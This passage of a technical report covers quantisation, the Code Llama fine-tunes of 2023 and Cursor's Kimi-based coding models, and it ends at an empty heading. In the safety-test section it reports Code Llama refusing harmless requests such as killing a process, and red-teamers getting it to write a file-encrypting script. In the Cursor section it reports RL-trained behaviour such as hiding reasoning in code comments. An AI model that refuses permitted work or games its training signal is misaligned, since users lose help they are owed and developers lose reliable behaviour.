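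At Q4_K_M the model generates text about two and a half times as fast as at 16 bits, because it loads fewer bytes for each token. It processes prompts 11% more slowly, because loading matters less when the chip handles many tokens together, and expanding the weights takes extra computation. Going below 4 bits saves more memory but adds little speed.

llama.cpp must also support the model's architecture. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has a new one, and Unsloth, a company that makes software for training and running open-weight models, published its GGUF files of K3 together with a modified version of llama.cpp. For such a model, the wait for a usable copy may depend more on programming than on the few hours of quantising.

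### Quantisation during training

GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp all round a model's weights after training. In quantisation-aware training, the model runs with rounded weights during training, so the loss includes the effect of rounding error. The optimiser updates a precise copy of each weight. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3 when the model runs. If small updates push the precise copy past 0.35, it is rounded to 0.4 instead.

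Rounding makes the gradient hard to use in training. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes its rounded value, so the calculated effect on the loss would nearly always be zero. Training programs usually avoid this problem by ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. This approximation lets the weights move towards values that still work well after rounding.

Quantisation-aware training needs the memory and data of a training run. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it could not easily scale to large language models, and that people therefore usually rounded the weights after training. Since then, developers have applied quantisation-aware training to some of the largest open-weight models.

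A related technique uses distillation to repair a model after rounding. *QATFactory* (2026) describes a version in which the original model serves as a fixed teacher for its own low-precision copy. For each token, training reduces the difference between the teacher's probabilities p_T and the student's p_S:

L = (1/n) Σ Σ p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and the outer one over the n positions in the text. The loss is zero when the copy gives every possible next token the same probability as the original does.

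This takes much more computation than GPTQ. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's open models, 100 training steps took about two hours and 1,024 GPU-hours for each candidate. Longer training on the same fine-tuning data did not improve the balance between accuracy and answer length. A large developer can easily supply that much computation, but a hobbyist is more likely to use GPTQ or llama.cpp.

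### Models released in 4-bit form

Some developers now quantise their models themselves and publish only the result. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* uses 4-bit whole numbers as its native format. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI used quantisation-aware training from the fine-tuning stage onwards, with weights in the MXFP4 format and 8-bit numbers for the signals between layers.

MXFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and, as the user-made model card *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* describes, gives each block of 32 weights one 8-bit scale, for a total of 4.25 bits per weight. Before scaling, a weight can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. These values are closest together near zero, where most weights lie.

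In the Hub discussion *Is moonshot AI team going to open source the full fp16 precision*, a user complained that Moonshot had released only a 4-bit K3 and withheld the 16-bit version. Others replied that the 4-bit version was the model, and one named OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b as further examples. Moonshot's description partly supports them. Pretraining came before the 4-bit stage, but the finished weights were trained to work after rounding, so a more precise copy would not necessarily be better.

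A model released in 4-bit form leaves less room for further compression. When Kimi K2 was released in 2025, the full model was 1.09 TB, about 8 bits per weight, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2* guide offered a 245 GB copy, less than a quarter of that size. For K3, Unsloth's "4-bit" file is only 3% smaller than its lossless one. A much smaller copy has to use well under 4 bits per weight, where rounding degrades the model more.

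Anyone fine-tuning K3 also has to start from the 4-bit weights. They can expand these to 16 bits, which takes four times the memory before counting gradients and optimiser state, or keep them compressed and train adapters on top, as in QLoRA.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 34 billion weights takes up 68 GB, which fits on an 80 GB data-centre GPU. Quantising it to 4.5 bits per weight reduces that to about 19 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer card with about 5 GB to spare.

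By the same calculation, K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits, 1.4 TB at 4 and 0.7 TB at 2. The actual files are somewhat larger. K3's native version is 1.56 TB, partly because the block scales add nearly 0.09 TB. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* page reports that the configuration file also exempts the attention layers and several other parts from quantisation.

The table lists hardware that can hold each version of K3. The 16-bit row is hypothetical.

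| Version of K3 | Size of weights | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 5.6 TB | three servers, each with eight 288 GB B300 GPUs |
| Native 4-bit | 1.56 TB | one server with eight B300 GPUs |
| Unsloth "2-bit" | 711 or 861 GB | one server with eight 141 GB H200 GPUs |
| Unsloth "1-bit" | 594 GB | four 192 GB B200 GPUs, or a Mac Studio linked to a 128 GB device |

A small difference in size can determine whether a model fits on a server. Eight B200 GPUs have 1,536 GB of memory between them, 24 GB too little for the native version of Kimi K3. An eight-GPU H200 server is also too small for the native version, but it can hold QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, which stores most of the weights in about 2.5 bits each.

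Unsloth's smallest file averages 1.7 bits per weight. In Unsloth's *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, it ran at 36 tokens per second on four B200s, which is fast enough for one person to use comfortably. By Unsloth's measurements, the quantised model's most likely next token matches the full model's 79% of the time.

Running a model also takes memory because the program stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the text. For OPT-175B, Frantar and colleagues put this at about 9 GB for 2,048 tokens. Newer architectures need less, but K3 accepts up to a million tokens, and a company that serves many customers needs this memory for each of them. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot recommends at least 64 GPUs or similar chips, several times as many as it takes to hold the weights alone.

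### Why mixture-of-experts models need so much memory

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its weights, rather than all of them as in a conventional, or dense, model. Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and a router selects 16 of them for each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Two more experts process every token. In all, each token uses 104 billion weights, or 3.7% of the total.

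At two operations per weight, K3 performs about 208 billion operations for each token, compared with 5.6 trillion for a dense model of the same size. But the next token may use different experts, so the program has to keep all of them available. If the model chose experts at random for each token, a 100-token passage would use more than 80% of the experts in each layer.

People with small machines can run a large model by splitting it between the GPU's own memory, which is fast but expensive, and the computer's main memory, which is slower and much cheaper. Unsloth's guide for Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion per token, puts the experts in main memory and the rest on a 24 GB GPU. With 256 GB of main memory, the 245 GB version produces about 5 tokens per second.

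This speed is possible because K2, at about 2 bits per weight, reads roughly 8 GB for each token. At five tokens per second, that is 40 GB per second, which the main memory of an ordinary desktop computer can supply. A dense model of the same size would have to read all 245 GB for each token, which would take about six seconds. The dense 34-billion-weight model, at 4.5 bits per weight, reads 19 GB per token. K2 has about 30 times as many weights but reads less than half as much per token, provided the machine has room for the whole model.

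## The Code Llama line, from Llama 2 to Phind and WizardCoder

In August 2023 Meta published Code Llama, a set of coding models, and within two days two other teams had published versions with much higher scores. All three disclosed how much data they used, so it is fairly clear what each stage of further training added and how much data it took.

### Dates

Meta released Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, on 18 July 2023. On 24 August it released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained further on code, in sizes of 7, 13 and 34 billion weights. Phind, a start-up with an AI assistant for programmers, published two fine-tuned versions of the 34-billion-weight model on 25 August. WizardLM, a group of researchers from Microsoft and Hong Kong Baptist University, followed with WizardCoder-Python-34B on 26 August. Meta added a Code Llama with 70 billion weights on 29 January 2024.

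Only the gaps after Code Llama's release on 24 August measure how fast outsiders worked, because Meta made Code Llama itself and had Llama 2's weights before anyone else. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) gives January 2023 to January 2024 as the training period for the whole family, so the work may have begun half a year before Llama 2 came out. Outsiders could not have made the 34-billion-weight version, because Meta never released Llama 2 in that size.

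### How Meta made Code Llama

Meta's team trained Llama 2 in up to four stages:

1. Code training used another 500 billion tokens, or 1 trillion for the 70-billion-weight model. Of these, 85% were code, 8% were text about code and 7% were ordinary text, which helped the model keep its general language skills.
2. Python training added 100 billion tokens, 75% of them Python, for the versions named Code Llama - Python.
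3. Long-context training used sequences of 16,384 tokens, four times as long as before.
4. Instruction tuning used about 5 billion tokens, for the versions named Code Llama - Instruct.

The code and Python stages are continued pretraining on a large scale. Meta did not have enough code to avoid repeating data, so it trained the model on the code collection about twice in the first stage and on the Python part nearly four more times in the second. In the code stage, Meta got the best results by keeping Llama 2's original learning rate, although developers usually lower the rate for further training.

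During code training, three of the four sizes also learned infilling, which is writing the missing middle of a file. A code editor needs this when a programmer types in the middle of a program. The training program cut a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the back, and marked the joins with special tokens. Ordinary next-token training then taught the model to write the middle after seeing both sides. Infilling lowered average scores on two coding benchmarks by 0.6 points at 7 billion weights and 1.1 points at 13 billion. Meta left it out of the 34-billion-weight model but included it in the 70-billion-weight model because so many users asked for it.

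The long-context stage required a change to how the model represents position. Llama 2 uses a method called RoPE, which rotates pairs of numbers in the model's internal signals by an amount that depends on where the token stands. At position n, pair i turns by the angle

n · θ^(−2i/d)

where d is the length of the list of numbers and θ is a constant, the base. When the model compares two tokens, the difference between their angles reflects how far apart they are. Meta raised θ from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which slows down every pair except the fastest one. A pair in the middle of the range (i = d/4) used to make a full turn every 628 tokens and now takes 6,283. With the slower rotation, distant tokens count for more. After up to 11,000 training steps with the new base, the models' predictions kept improving as the text grew well beyond 16,384 tokens, and they remained stable up to about 100,000.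 On HumanEval, whose problems are short, the change cost half a point on average.

For instruction tuning, Meta reused the conversations it had collected to make Llama 2 helpful and safe, but few of them involved programming. Hiring professional developers to write programming examples would have been expensive, so the team generated them with its own models. Llama 2 70B wrote 62,000 interview-style questions, and removing duplicates left about 52,000. For each question, Code Llama 7B wrote tests and ten solutions, and a program kept the first solution that passed. This left about 14,000 problems with tested answers. The team used the smallest model for this step because, for the same computation, ten attempts from it were more useful than fewer attempts from the 34-billion-weight model.

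### What each stage added

Rozière and colleagues report these HumanEval pass@1 scores, in percent:

| Model | 7B | 13B | 34B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.2 | 20.1 | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Code Llama | 33.5 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 53.0 |
| Code Llama - Python | 38.4 | 43.3 | 53.7 | 57.3 |
| Code Llama - Instruct | 34.8 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 67.8 |
| "Unnatural" Code Llama (unreleased) | – | – | 62.2 | – |

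Code training produced by far the largest gain from Meta's continued pretraining. It more than doubled the score at 34 billion weights and took the 7-billion-weight model past a Llama 2 model ten times its size. Python training added another 4.9 points at 34 billion weights, but the average score in six other programming languages fell from 36.4% to 35.1%.

Mathematics scores fell more. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama 2 34B solved 42.2% and Code Llama 34B solved 32.7%, even though Meta had mixed in ordinary text to prevent such losses. The HumanEval scores are also a poor guide to performance on harder programming problems. Code Llama 34B solved 2.9% of the competition-level problems in APPS, another benchmark, when given five attempts at each.

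Meta's team made the "Unnatural" version by fine-tuning Code Llama - Python 34B on 15,000 instructions that a language model had generated. Its HumanEval score rose by 8.5 points, nearly twice the gain from training on 100 billion tokens of Python. Meta did not release this model but published the result, so readers of the paper knew from the first day that a small fine-tune could bring a large improvement. The official Instruct version at the same size scored 7.3 points below plain Code Llama. Its training data prioritised safety, and the team found that longer training on it tended to make the model worse at coding.

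To find out how much Llama 2 had contributed, the team trained a second 7-billion-weight model on the same code data, starting from random weights. Its final loss only matched what Code Llama had reached about halfway through training, after 240 billion fewer tokens, and the gap between the two was still widening. Codex, by contrast, had gained no lasting advantage from starting from a pretrained model.

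In this experiment, starting from Llama 2 saved at least 240 billion tokens of code training, and probably more, since the model trained from scratch would have needed much longer to catch up. The saving is still far smaller than the 2 trillion tokens of Llama 2's own pretraining, of which only 80 billion were code. Most of that pretraining was therefore not essential for achieving low loss on code, though it may matter more than this loss suggests when a model has to understand requests in English.

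### Safety tests of the Instruct models

Meta tested plain Code Llama and the Instruct versions for false and toxic answers. In the 34-billion-weight model, instruction tuning raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 34.6% to 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On ToxiGen, another test, the share of toxic output fell from 17.6% to zero. Llama 2's chat version did better on TruthfulQA, at 67.2%.

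Twenty-five Meta employees, some of them specialists in malware and computer intrusion, also tried to make the models write harmful code. The model refused to help write ransomware, but it did write a script to encrypt every file in a user's home directory, which also has innocent uses. Some of the specialists doubted that this mattered much, since malicious code is already easy to find online and writing it is seldom the hard part of an attack. The model also occasionally refused harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a process.

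The team then gave Code Llama - Instruct and ChatGPT prompts that asked for malicious code, and scored the replies for safety. Code Llama did better, but the team scored the replies with the safety model that Meta had built for Llama 2. Meta had also used Llama 2's safety data to train Code Llama - Instruct, so the comparison probably favoured Meta's model.

None of these results applies to the later derivatives. Phind and WizardLM started from Code Llama and Code Llama - Python, which had not gone through the safety training. Phind warns in its model card that the model has had "very limited testing".

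### Phind and WizardCoder

Phind's *Beating GPT-4 on HumanEval with a fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B* (2023) describes fine-tuning on about 80,000 programming problems with solutions, written as questions and answers rather than as unfinished functions. Phind trained on the full set twice, updating all the weights instead of training an adapter. The run took three hours on 32 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each. Phind's model card lists 90 GPU-hours, or $270 at the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier.

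Phind's fine-tuned version of Code Llama 34B scored 67.6% on HumanEval, up from 48.8%, and its version of Code Llama - Python 34B scored 69.5%, up from 53.7%. Phind reported that a second version of its model soon reached 73.8%.

WizardLM started from Code Llama - Python 34B and used data whose origin is public. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WizardCoder*, took Code Alpaca, a free set of about 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, and asked GPT-3.5 to make the exercises harder. Each request named one of five ways to do so:

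- add a constraint
- replace a common requirement with a rarer one
- require more steps of reasoning
- include a piece of wrong code to mislead the solver
- ask for tighter limits on time or memory

GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers. After each round, the team fine-tuned a model on everything collected so far, and stopped when performance on a separate set of problems fell. The final collection had about 78,000 examples. Training took 200 steps of 512 examples each, or about 1.3 passes through the collection.

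WizardCoder scored 73.2% with one answer to each problem and 71.5% averaged over 200 answers. Its starting weights came from Meta and its training data from OpenAI's models, so it is partly a product of distillation.

The WizardLM team could move so fast because it had already done most of the work. In June 2023 it had used the same method on StarCoder, an older open-weight coding model with 15 billion weights, and raised the model's score from 33.6% to 57.3%. When Code Llama appeared, the team could apply this tested method to a better base model. Phind cannot have written 80,000 problems in one or two days either. That time covers only the training on the new weights, not the weeks or months of preparing the data.

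It is also unclear how much new skill the fine-tuning created. Code Llama - Python 34B solved 53.7% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt but 82.8% within ten attempts. The base model could probably already produce many of the solutions that Phind's model gave on its first attempt, and training on good answers made them more likely to come first. Phind gave a similar explanation when asked on Hugging Face about the high score, replying that its training set "mostly helps align" the model and that Code Llama was strong to begin with. The improvement is still real for a user who asks only once, but the base model's score over many attempts would have been a better advance indication of what the release made possible.

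### A compute ladder

The table below estimates the computation in each stage, using the 6ND rule and 34 billion weights. Meta reports GPU-hours only as a total for all twelve Code Llama models, 1.4 million on A100s. By the same rule, those twelve took about 6.7 × 10²³ operations, which implies a sustained rate of roughly 130 trillion operations a second per GPU. The entry for Phind is this rate multiplied by its 90 GPU-hours.

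| Stage | Tokens | Operations | Fraction of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 pretraining | 2 trillion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Code training | 500 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1/4 |
| Python training | 100 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | 1/20 |
| Long-context training | 11 billion | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1/180 |
| Instruction tuning (Meta) | 5 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1/400 |
| WizardCoder | up to 210 million | up to 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1/9,500 |
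| Phind | about 200 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1/9,700 |

Phind's fine-tuning may have used somewhat more computation than this. If every example had filled the maximum length of 4,096 tokens, the run would have processed 655 million tokens and used about 1/3,000 of the computation used in pretraining. In either case, the fraction is between 1/10,000 and 1/1,000.

At the estimated rate, code training took about 220,000 GPU-hours for the 34-billion-weight model, or some $650,000 at $3 an hour. Together with the Python and long-context stages, it comes to about 31% of the pretraining computation, just under the one-third share at which EU guidelines give whoever modifies a model a provider's duties. A well-funded start-up could have afforded this training, but it was too large for a weekend project. Meta's release let people who could pay only for the final fine-tuning build on it.

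More training computation did not always produce a higher HumanEval score. Training Code Llama 70B on code took about 4.2 × 10²³ operations, as much as pretraining Llama 2 34B. The best resulting model scored 67.8% in January 2024, five months after WizardCoder reached 73.2% with a base model half the size.

### Did Phind's model beat GPT-4?

Phind's claim to have beaten GPT-4 relied on the 67% score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 in March 2023. The news site The Decoder repeated the claim in *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*, but later added a note that WizardLM had tested GPT-4 through OpenAI's API on 26 August and measured 82%. In the same test, WizardLM measured 72.5% for ChatGPT, against OpenAI's published 48.1%. In its model card, which TheBloke reproduces in *WizardCoder Python 34B V1.0*, WizardLM gives both pairs of figures and claims to have beaten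 the 15 March version of GPT-4.

Phind knew of higher scores for GPT-4 but argued against using them. It saw no concrete evidence that GPT-4 had become better at coding since March, and said the higher scores lacked the contamination analysis that supported OpenAI's own. The contamination argument has some merit, but two models should be compared by testing them at the same time and in the same way. In the only such comparison available that week, Phind's better model scored 12.5 points below GPT-4.

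Even against the March score, the lead was tiny. A score of 67.6% means 111 of 164 problems, 69.5% means 114, and GPT-4's 67% corresponds to about 110. If the 164 problems are a random sample of problems of their kind, the standard error of a 67% score is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 164) ≈ 0.037

so the 95% margin is about 7 points in each direction. Two models that answer the same problems can be compared a little more precisely, depending on how often they differ. If one model succeeded and the other failed on 30 of the problems, the margin for the difference between them would be about 6.5 points. Phind's lead of one to four problems is well inside that. Its published test script also draws a single, partly random answer to each problem, so running it again could move the score by a problem or two.

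#### Rephrased test problems

A high HumanEval score in 2023 may not have meant that a model could program. Phind checked its training data for HumanEval problems with the method OpenAI had used for GPT-4. For each problem, a program picked three random stretches of 50 characters and searched for them in the training examples. It found no matches.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that such a check can miss rephrased test problems in training data. They had a strong language model rewrite the HumanEval problems and solutions with different names, style and structure until string matching no longer flagged them, then fine-tuned Code Llama on the result. The 13-billion-weight model's HumanEval score rose from 36.0% to 81.1%, and the 7-billion-weight model's from 32.9% to 67.7%. Translating the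 solutions into five other programming languages was enough to raise the larger model's score to 67.1%, the same as GPT-4's March score. In their LMSYS blog post, *Catch me if you can!* (2023), the researchers first presented the model as a breakthrough and said they had followed OpenAI's method and found no contamination.

Yang and colleagues deliberately trained on the test, but there is no evidence that Phind did. Phind kept its data private, so outsiders cannot check. When rombodawg asked in *True humaneval score or NewHope repeat?* whether the company would publish the dataset, it replied that the data was part of its "secret sauce".

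WizardCoder's data is easier to assess. Yang's team used GPT-4 to compare HumanEval with popular training sets, and found rephrased versions of 21 of its 164 problems (12.8%) in Code Alpaca, the collection from which WizardLM started. Luo and colleagues describe steps they took to prevent leakage. If those steps failed completely and the model learned all 21 solutions, leakage would account for about 6 points of a gain of 18 to 20, because the base model would have solved about half of those problems anyway. Contamination from this source could have inflated WizardCoder's score but is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

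GPT-4's score has the same weakness. According to Yang and colleagues, OpenAI's own report found a quarter of HumanEval in GPT-4's training data.

#### Stricter tests and other problems

Scores on harder or different tests help separate real improvement from luck and data leakage. *Magicoder* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists results for several models under the same conditions. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with about 80 times as many tests, and MBPP is a separate set of short Python problems.

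| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama - Python 34B | 51.8 | 42.7 | 67.2 |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 |
| ChatGPT (November 2023) | 72.6 | 65.9 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 85.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 |

WizardCoder's gain over its base on HumanEval is almost the same with the extra tests, at 21.9 points with them and 21.4 without, so it was not merely a result of weak tests passing incorrect programs. On MBPP, though, the gain is only 6 points. An improvement in general programming skill should have raised the two scores more evenly, so a good part of the HumanEval gain was probably specific to problems of that form. GPT-4's lead over WizardCoder grows from 12 points to 17 under the stricter tests.

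Phind's models thus matched the GPT-4 score that OpenAI had published five months earlier on HumanEval, a single test of short functions, but they did not match the version of GPT-4 available to customers in August. Researchers have since moved to other benchmarks. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes HumanEval as no longer sufficient for judging what models can do.

### Magicoder and Llemma

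People continued to build on Code Llama through the autumn. In December 2023, a team at the University of Illinois and Tsinghua University published Magicoder, which had 7 billion weights and performed about as well as the August derivatives with 34 billion. The team thought earlier training sets were too narrow, since Code Alpaca had grown out of 21 sample tasks. They took 80,000 random fragments of real code, each 1 to 15 lines long, and asked ChatGPT to invent a programming problem inspired by each one and solve it.

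Fine-tuning Code Llama - Python 7B on the resulting 75,000 examples raised its HumanEval score from 37.8% to 60.4%. Training on another 110,000 examples, from a public imitation of WizardLM's method, raised the score to 70.7%. The resulting model scored 66.5% on HumanEval+, about two points above WizardCoder 34B. As with WizardCoder, the total gain on MBPP was about a third as large as on HumanEval.

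Wei and colleagues published their data, so others can check it for leaked test problems. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the 75,000 examples were less similar to HumanEval than Code Alpaca or the imitation of WizardLM's data were. The ChatGPT step was also necessary. The model got worse when the team fine-tuned it directly on comments and functions from real projects.

Magicoder's two training sets also worked on a different base model. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-weight coding model on them raised its score to 76.8%. A good training set can stay useful after the model it was made for is superseded, because its owners can reuse it on each new open-weight release.

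Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) turned Code Llama into Llemma, a mathematics model, in October 2023, less than ten weeks after Code Llama's release. They collected 55 billion tokens of scientific papers, web pages about mathematics and mathematical code, and used continued pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Training the 34-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens took about 47,000 A100 GPU-hours, a little over a week on the team's 256 GPUs.

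| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 29.6 | 12.2 |
| Llemma 34B | 51.5 | 25.0 |
| Minerva 62B (Google, unreleased) | 52.4 | 27.6 |

MATH consists of problems from high-school competitions. Llemma more than regained the mathematical ability that Llama 2 had lost through code training, and it came close to a Google model nearly twice its size whose weights were never public. It also improved slightly at writing proofs that a computer can check, from 22.1% to 25.8% on a set of problems in the proof language Lean.

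Training Llemma took 1/40 of the compute used to pretrain Llama 2, and about 240 times the compute used for Phind. At $3 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $140,000. The team came from universities and the non-profit EleutherAI, so work on this scale was feasible for academics with access to a large cluster but not for hobbyists.

### The first quantised copies

The Hub user TheBloke, who specialised in quantising other people's models, published WizardCoder 34B in twelve GGUF versions, ranging from 14.2 to 35.9 GB, along with GPTQ and AWQ copies. The recommended 4-bit file is 20.2 GB and needs about 22.7 GB of memory, so it can run on an ordinary computer with 32 GB.

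The exact day of the first quantised copy is uncertain. The llama.cpp developers introduced the GGUF format on 21 August, three days before Code Llama came out. TheBloke's WizardCoder files use a revised version of the format that llama.cpp could read from 27 August, the day after WizardCoder's release. Ollama's *wizardcoder:34b-python-q8_0* (2023) gives a firm date of 7 September for WizardCoder's initial release on Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers. Quantised copies of the 34-billion-weight model were therefore available within 12 days of WizardCoder's release and 14 days of Code Llama's, and perhaps much sooner.

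The 73.2% on the card is the original model's score, not a measure of how well these copies program. TheBloke describes their loss of quality only in words, from "extremely low" for the 6-bit file to "significant" for the smallest.

### One line of models as evidence

In August 2023, Phind and WizardLM showed that outsiders can raise a released model's benchmark score by 15 points or more without months of work or a large company's budget. This pace may not be typical, because the two teams became known for models that did well. Other teams may have fine-tuned Code Llama in the same week, gained little and published nothing, and no one has counted them.

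Meta, Phind, WizardLM and the Magicoder team each used different data and all saw large improvements, so the size of the gain does not depend on one dataset. But all four started from Code Llama - Python in at least one experiment, and all four reported success on the same 164 short problems. The gains came quickly because the base was a strong coding model that was not yet good at answering questions, Meta had already found that a small fine-tune helped, and at least two of the teams could buy training examples from a better closed model.

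Models with a trillion weights, trained by reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, offer fewer of these advantages, because further training costs more and their developers have usually done the instruction tuning already. The companies that built coding products on Kimi's weights in 2026 started from models of this kind.

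## Commercial coding models built on Kimi weights in 2026

Cursor and Cognition released five models built on Kimi weights between March and November 2026. Cursor makes a code editor, and Cognition makes Devin, which carries out whole programming tasks. Both companies needed a coding agent, a model that works on a task over many steps until the task is done.

| Fork | Company | Launch | Base model |
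|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Cursor | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | by 10 June 2026 | Kimi K2.5 |
| SWE-1.7 | Cognition | 8 July 2026 | Kimi K2.7 Code |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | 10 September 2026 | Kimi K3 |
| SWE-2.1 | Cognition | 24 November 2026 | Kimi K3 |

### How Cursor prepared Kimi K2.5

Before training Composer 2, Cursor compared three open-weight models. It left out tests of agentic skills because reinforcement learning can change those skills so much that early scores predict little.

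| Test | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding facts, correct answers | 83.2% | 68.9% | 79.2% |
| Error in recreating a file after many edits (lower is better) | 86 | 66 | 92 |
| Total loss on Cursor's own code, in millions (lower is better) | 13.81 | 11.75 | 14.11 |

DeepSeek V3.2 did better than Kimi K2.5 on two of the three tests, but Cursor chose Kimi for its strong overall results and because it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems. If Moonshot had not released K2.5's weights, Cursor could probably have built a similar product on one of the other models.

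Cursor first continued pretraining K2.5, which has about a trillion weights, on a large collection of text, most of it code. Most of this stage used sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended them to 256,000, followed by a brief fine-tuning on selected coding tasks.

To test whether continued pretraining helps the later RL, Cursor trained three versions of a much smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining. It fine-tuned each on a small dataset and then gave each an identical RL run. The versions with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. Measuring loss takes much less compute than RL, so a company can use it to forecast how much RL will achieve. But three versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, and K2.5 has more than thirty times as many weights.

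### Reinforcement learning in a copy of the product

To keep training as close as possible to real use, Cursor ran the RL stage in a copy of its product. The model had the same tools as in the editor, and a duplicate of Cursor's servers handled functions such as code search. Cursor chose the mix of tasks to match what its customers commonly request. Training never used the same task twice.

The reward also depended on effort. For each attempt, Cursor added up the tokens, tool calls and turns, with different weights, into a number x and subtracted a penalty:

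C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, efforts of 3, 8 and 15 incur penalties of 2, 4 and 6. Each further step adds less to the penalty than the one before. This gives the model a strong incentive to finish easy tasks quickly, but still lets it work for hundreds of steps on hard ones.

When a task involves more text than the model can take in at once, the model summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. Every token in the chain, including those in the summaries, receives the reward for the final result, so training favours summaries that preserve the information needed later.

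RL also produced behaviour that Cursor did not want. The model sometimes left long stretches of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor added rewards and penalties to correct such problems as they appeared.

#### New solutions or more reliable ones

Much of the gain from fine-tuning Code Llama in 2023 may have come from making the model more likely to give a good answer on its first attempt. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning works the same way. If so, the average score should rise while the best-of-K score, which counts only the best of K attempts, stays flat.

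Both scores rose together during Cursor's training run, on held-out tasks and on Cursor's own benchmark. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems. The result is evidence, at least at this scale, against the idea that RL only changes how often a model uses skills it already has. K2.5 might still find the same solutions if given many more attempts than Cursor allowed.

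### How much of the training was Cursor's own

Cursor's failure to name Kimi at the launch led to a dispute, during which Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base (post of 20 March 2026, quoted by Dataconomy). By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. Phind's fine-tuning in 2023 used less than a thousandth of the compute spent on its base model.

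According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor said its own training accounted for 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5. If the other 15% was used to train the base model, K2.5, Cursor's training used 5.7 times as much compute as K2.5's, and nearly twice as much as Cursor's training for Composer 2.

By these figures, Moonshot's release saved Cursor a quarter of the total compute for Composer 2, and less for its successor. Those shares understate Moonshot's contribution, because pretraining supplies most of what a model knows and RL teaches it far less for the same compute. Using K2.5 also saved Cursor the time and trial runs that full pretraining requires. Robinson said the company would do a full pretraining in the future.

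### Why the gain depends on the test

Cursor tested Composer 2 and its base model, Kimi K2.5, on three benchmarks. For the two public benchmarks, it also lists the scores Moonshot reported for K2.5.

| Test | K2.5, tested by Cursor | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

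The improvement is 25.3 points on CursorBench and between 10.9 and 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench, where the model works through a command line. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real bug reports, it is either 8.6 points or 0.7. Cursor says the two models perform similarly on that test.

The two scores for K2.5 differ because of the harness, the program that supplies a model's instructions and tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness and GLM-5 scored 6.4 lower, while two Claude Opus models scored 2.0 and 2.4 lower. Composer 2 was trained in that harness, so some of its lead over K2.5 comes from familiarity with Cursor's tools.

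CursorBench tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers. In one, a user complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The cause is a fault in a build tool, and the model has to find it by comparing the code with server logs full of unrelated warnings. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the SWE-bench tests, and has a much shorter description.

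These tasks are private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training, as it may have with public tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, because they increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen. K2.5's public scores could be too high for the same reason, which would make Composer 2's gain on those tests look too small. But Cursor wrote the private test, built the harness and selected the training tasks to resemble its users' work. The 25 points are therefore a fair guide to what Cursor's customers gain, but they don't reliably show how much better the model programs elsewhere.

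### Composer 2.5

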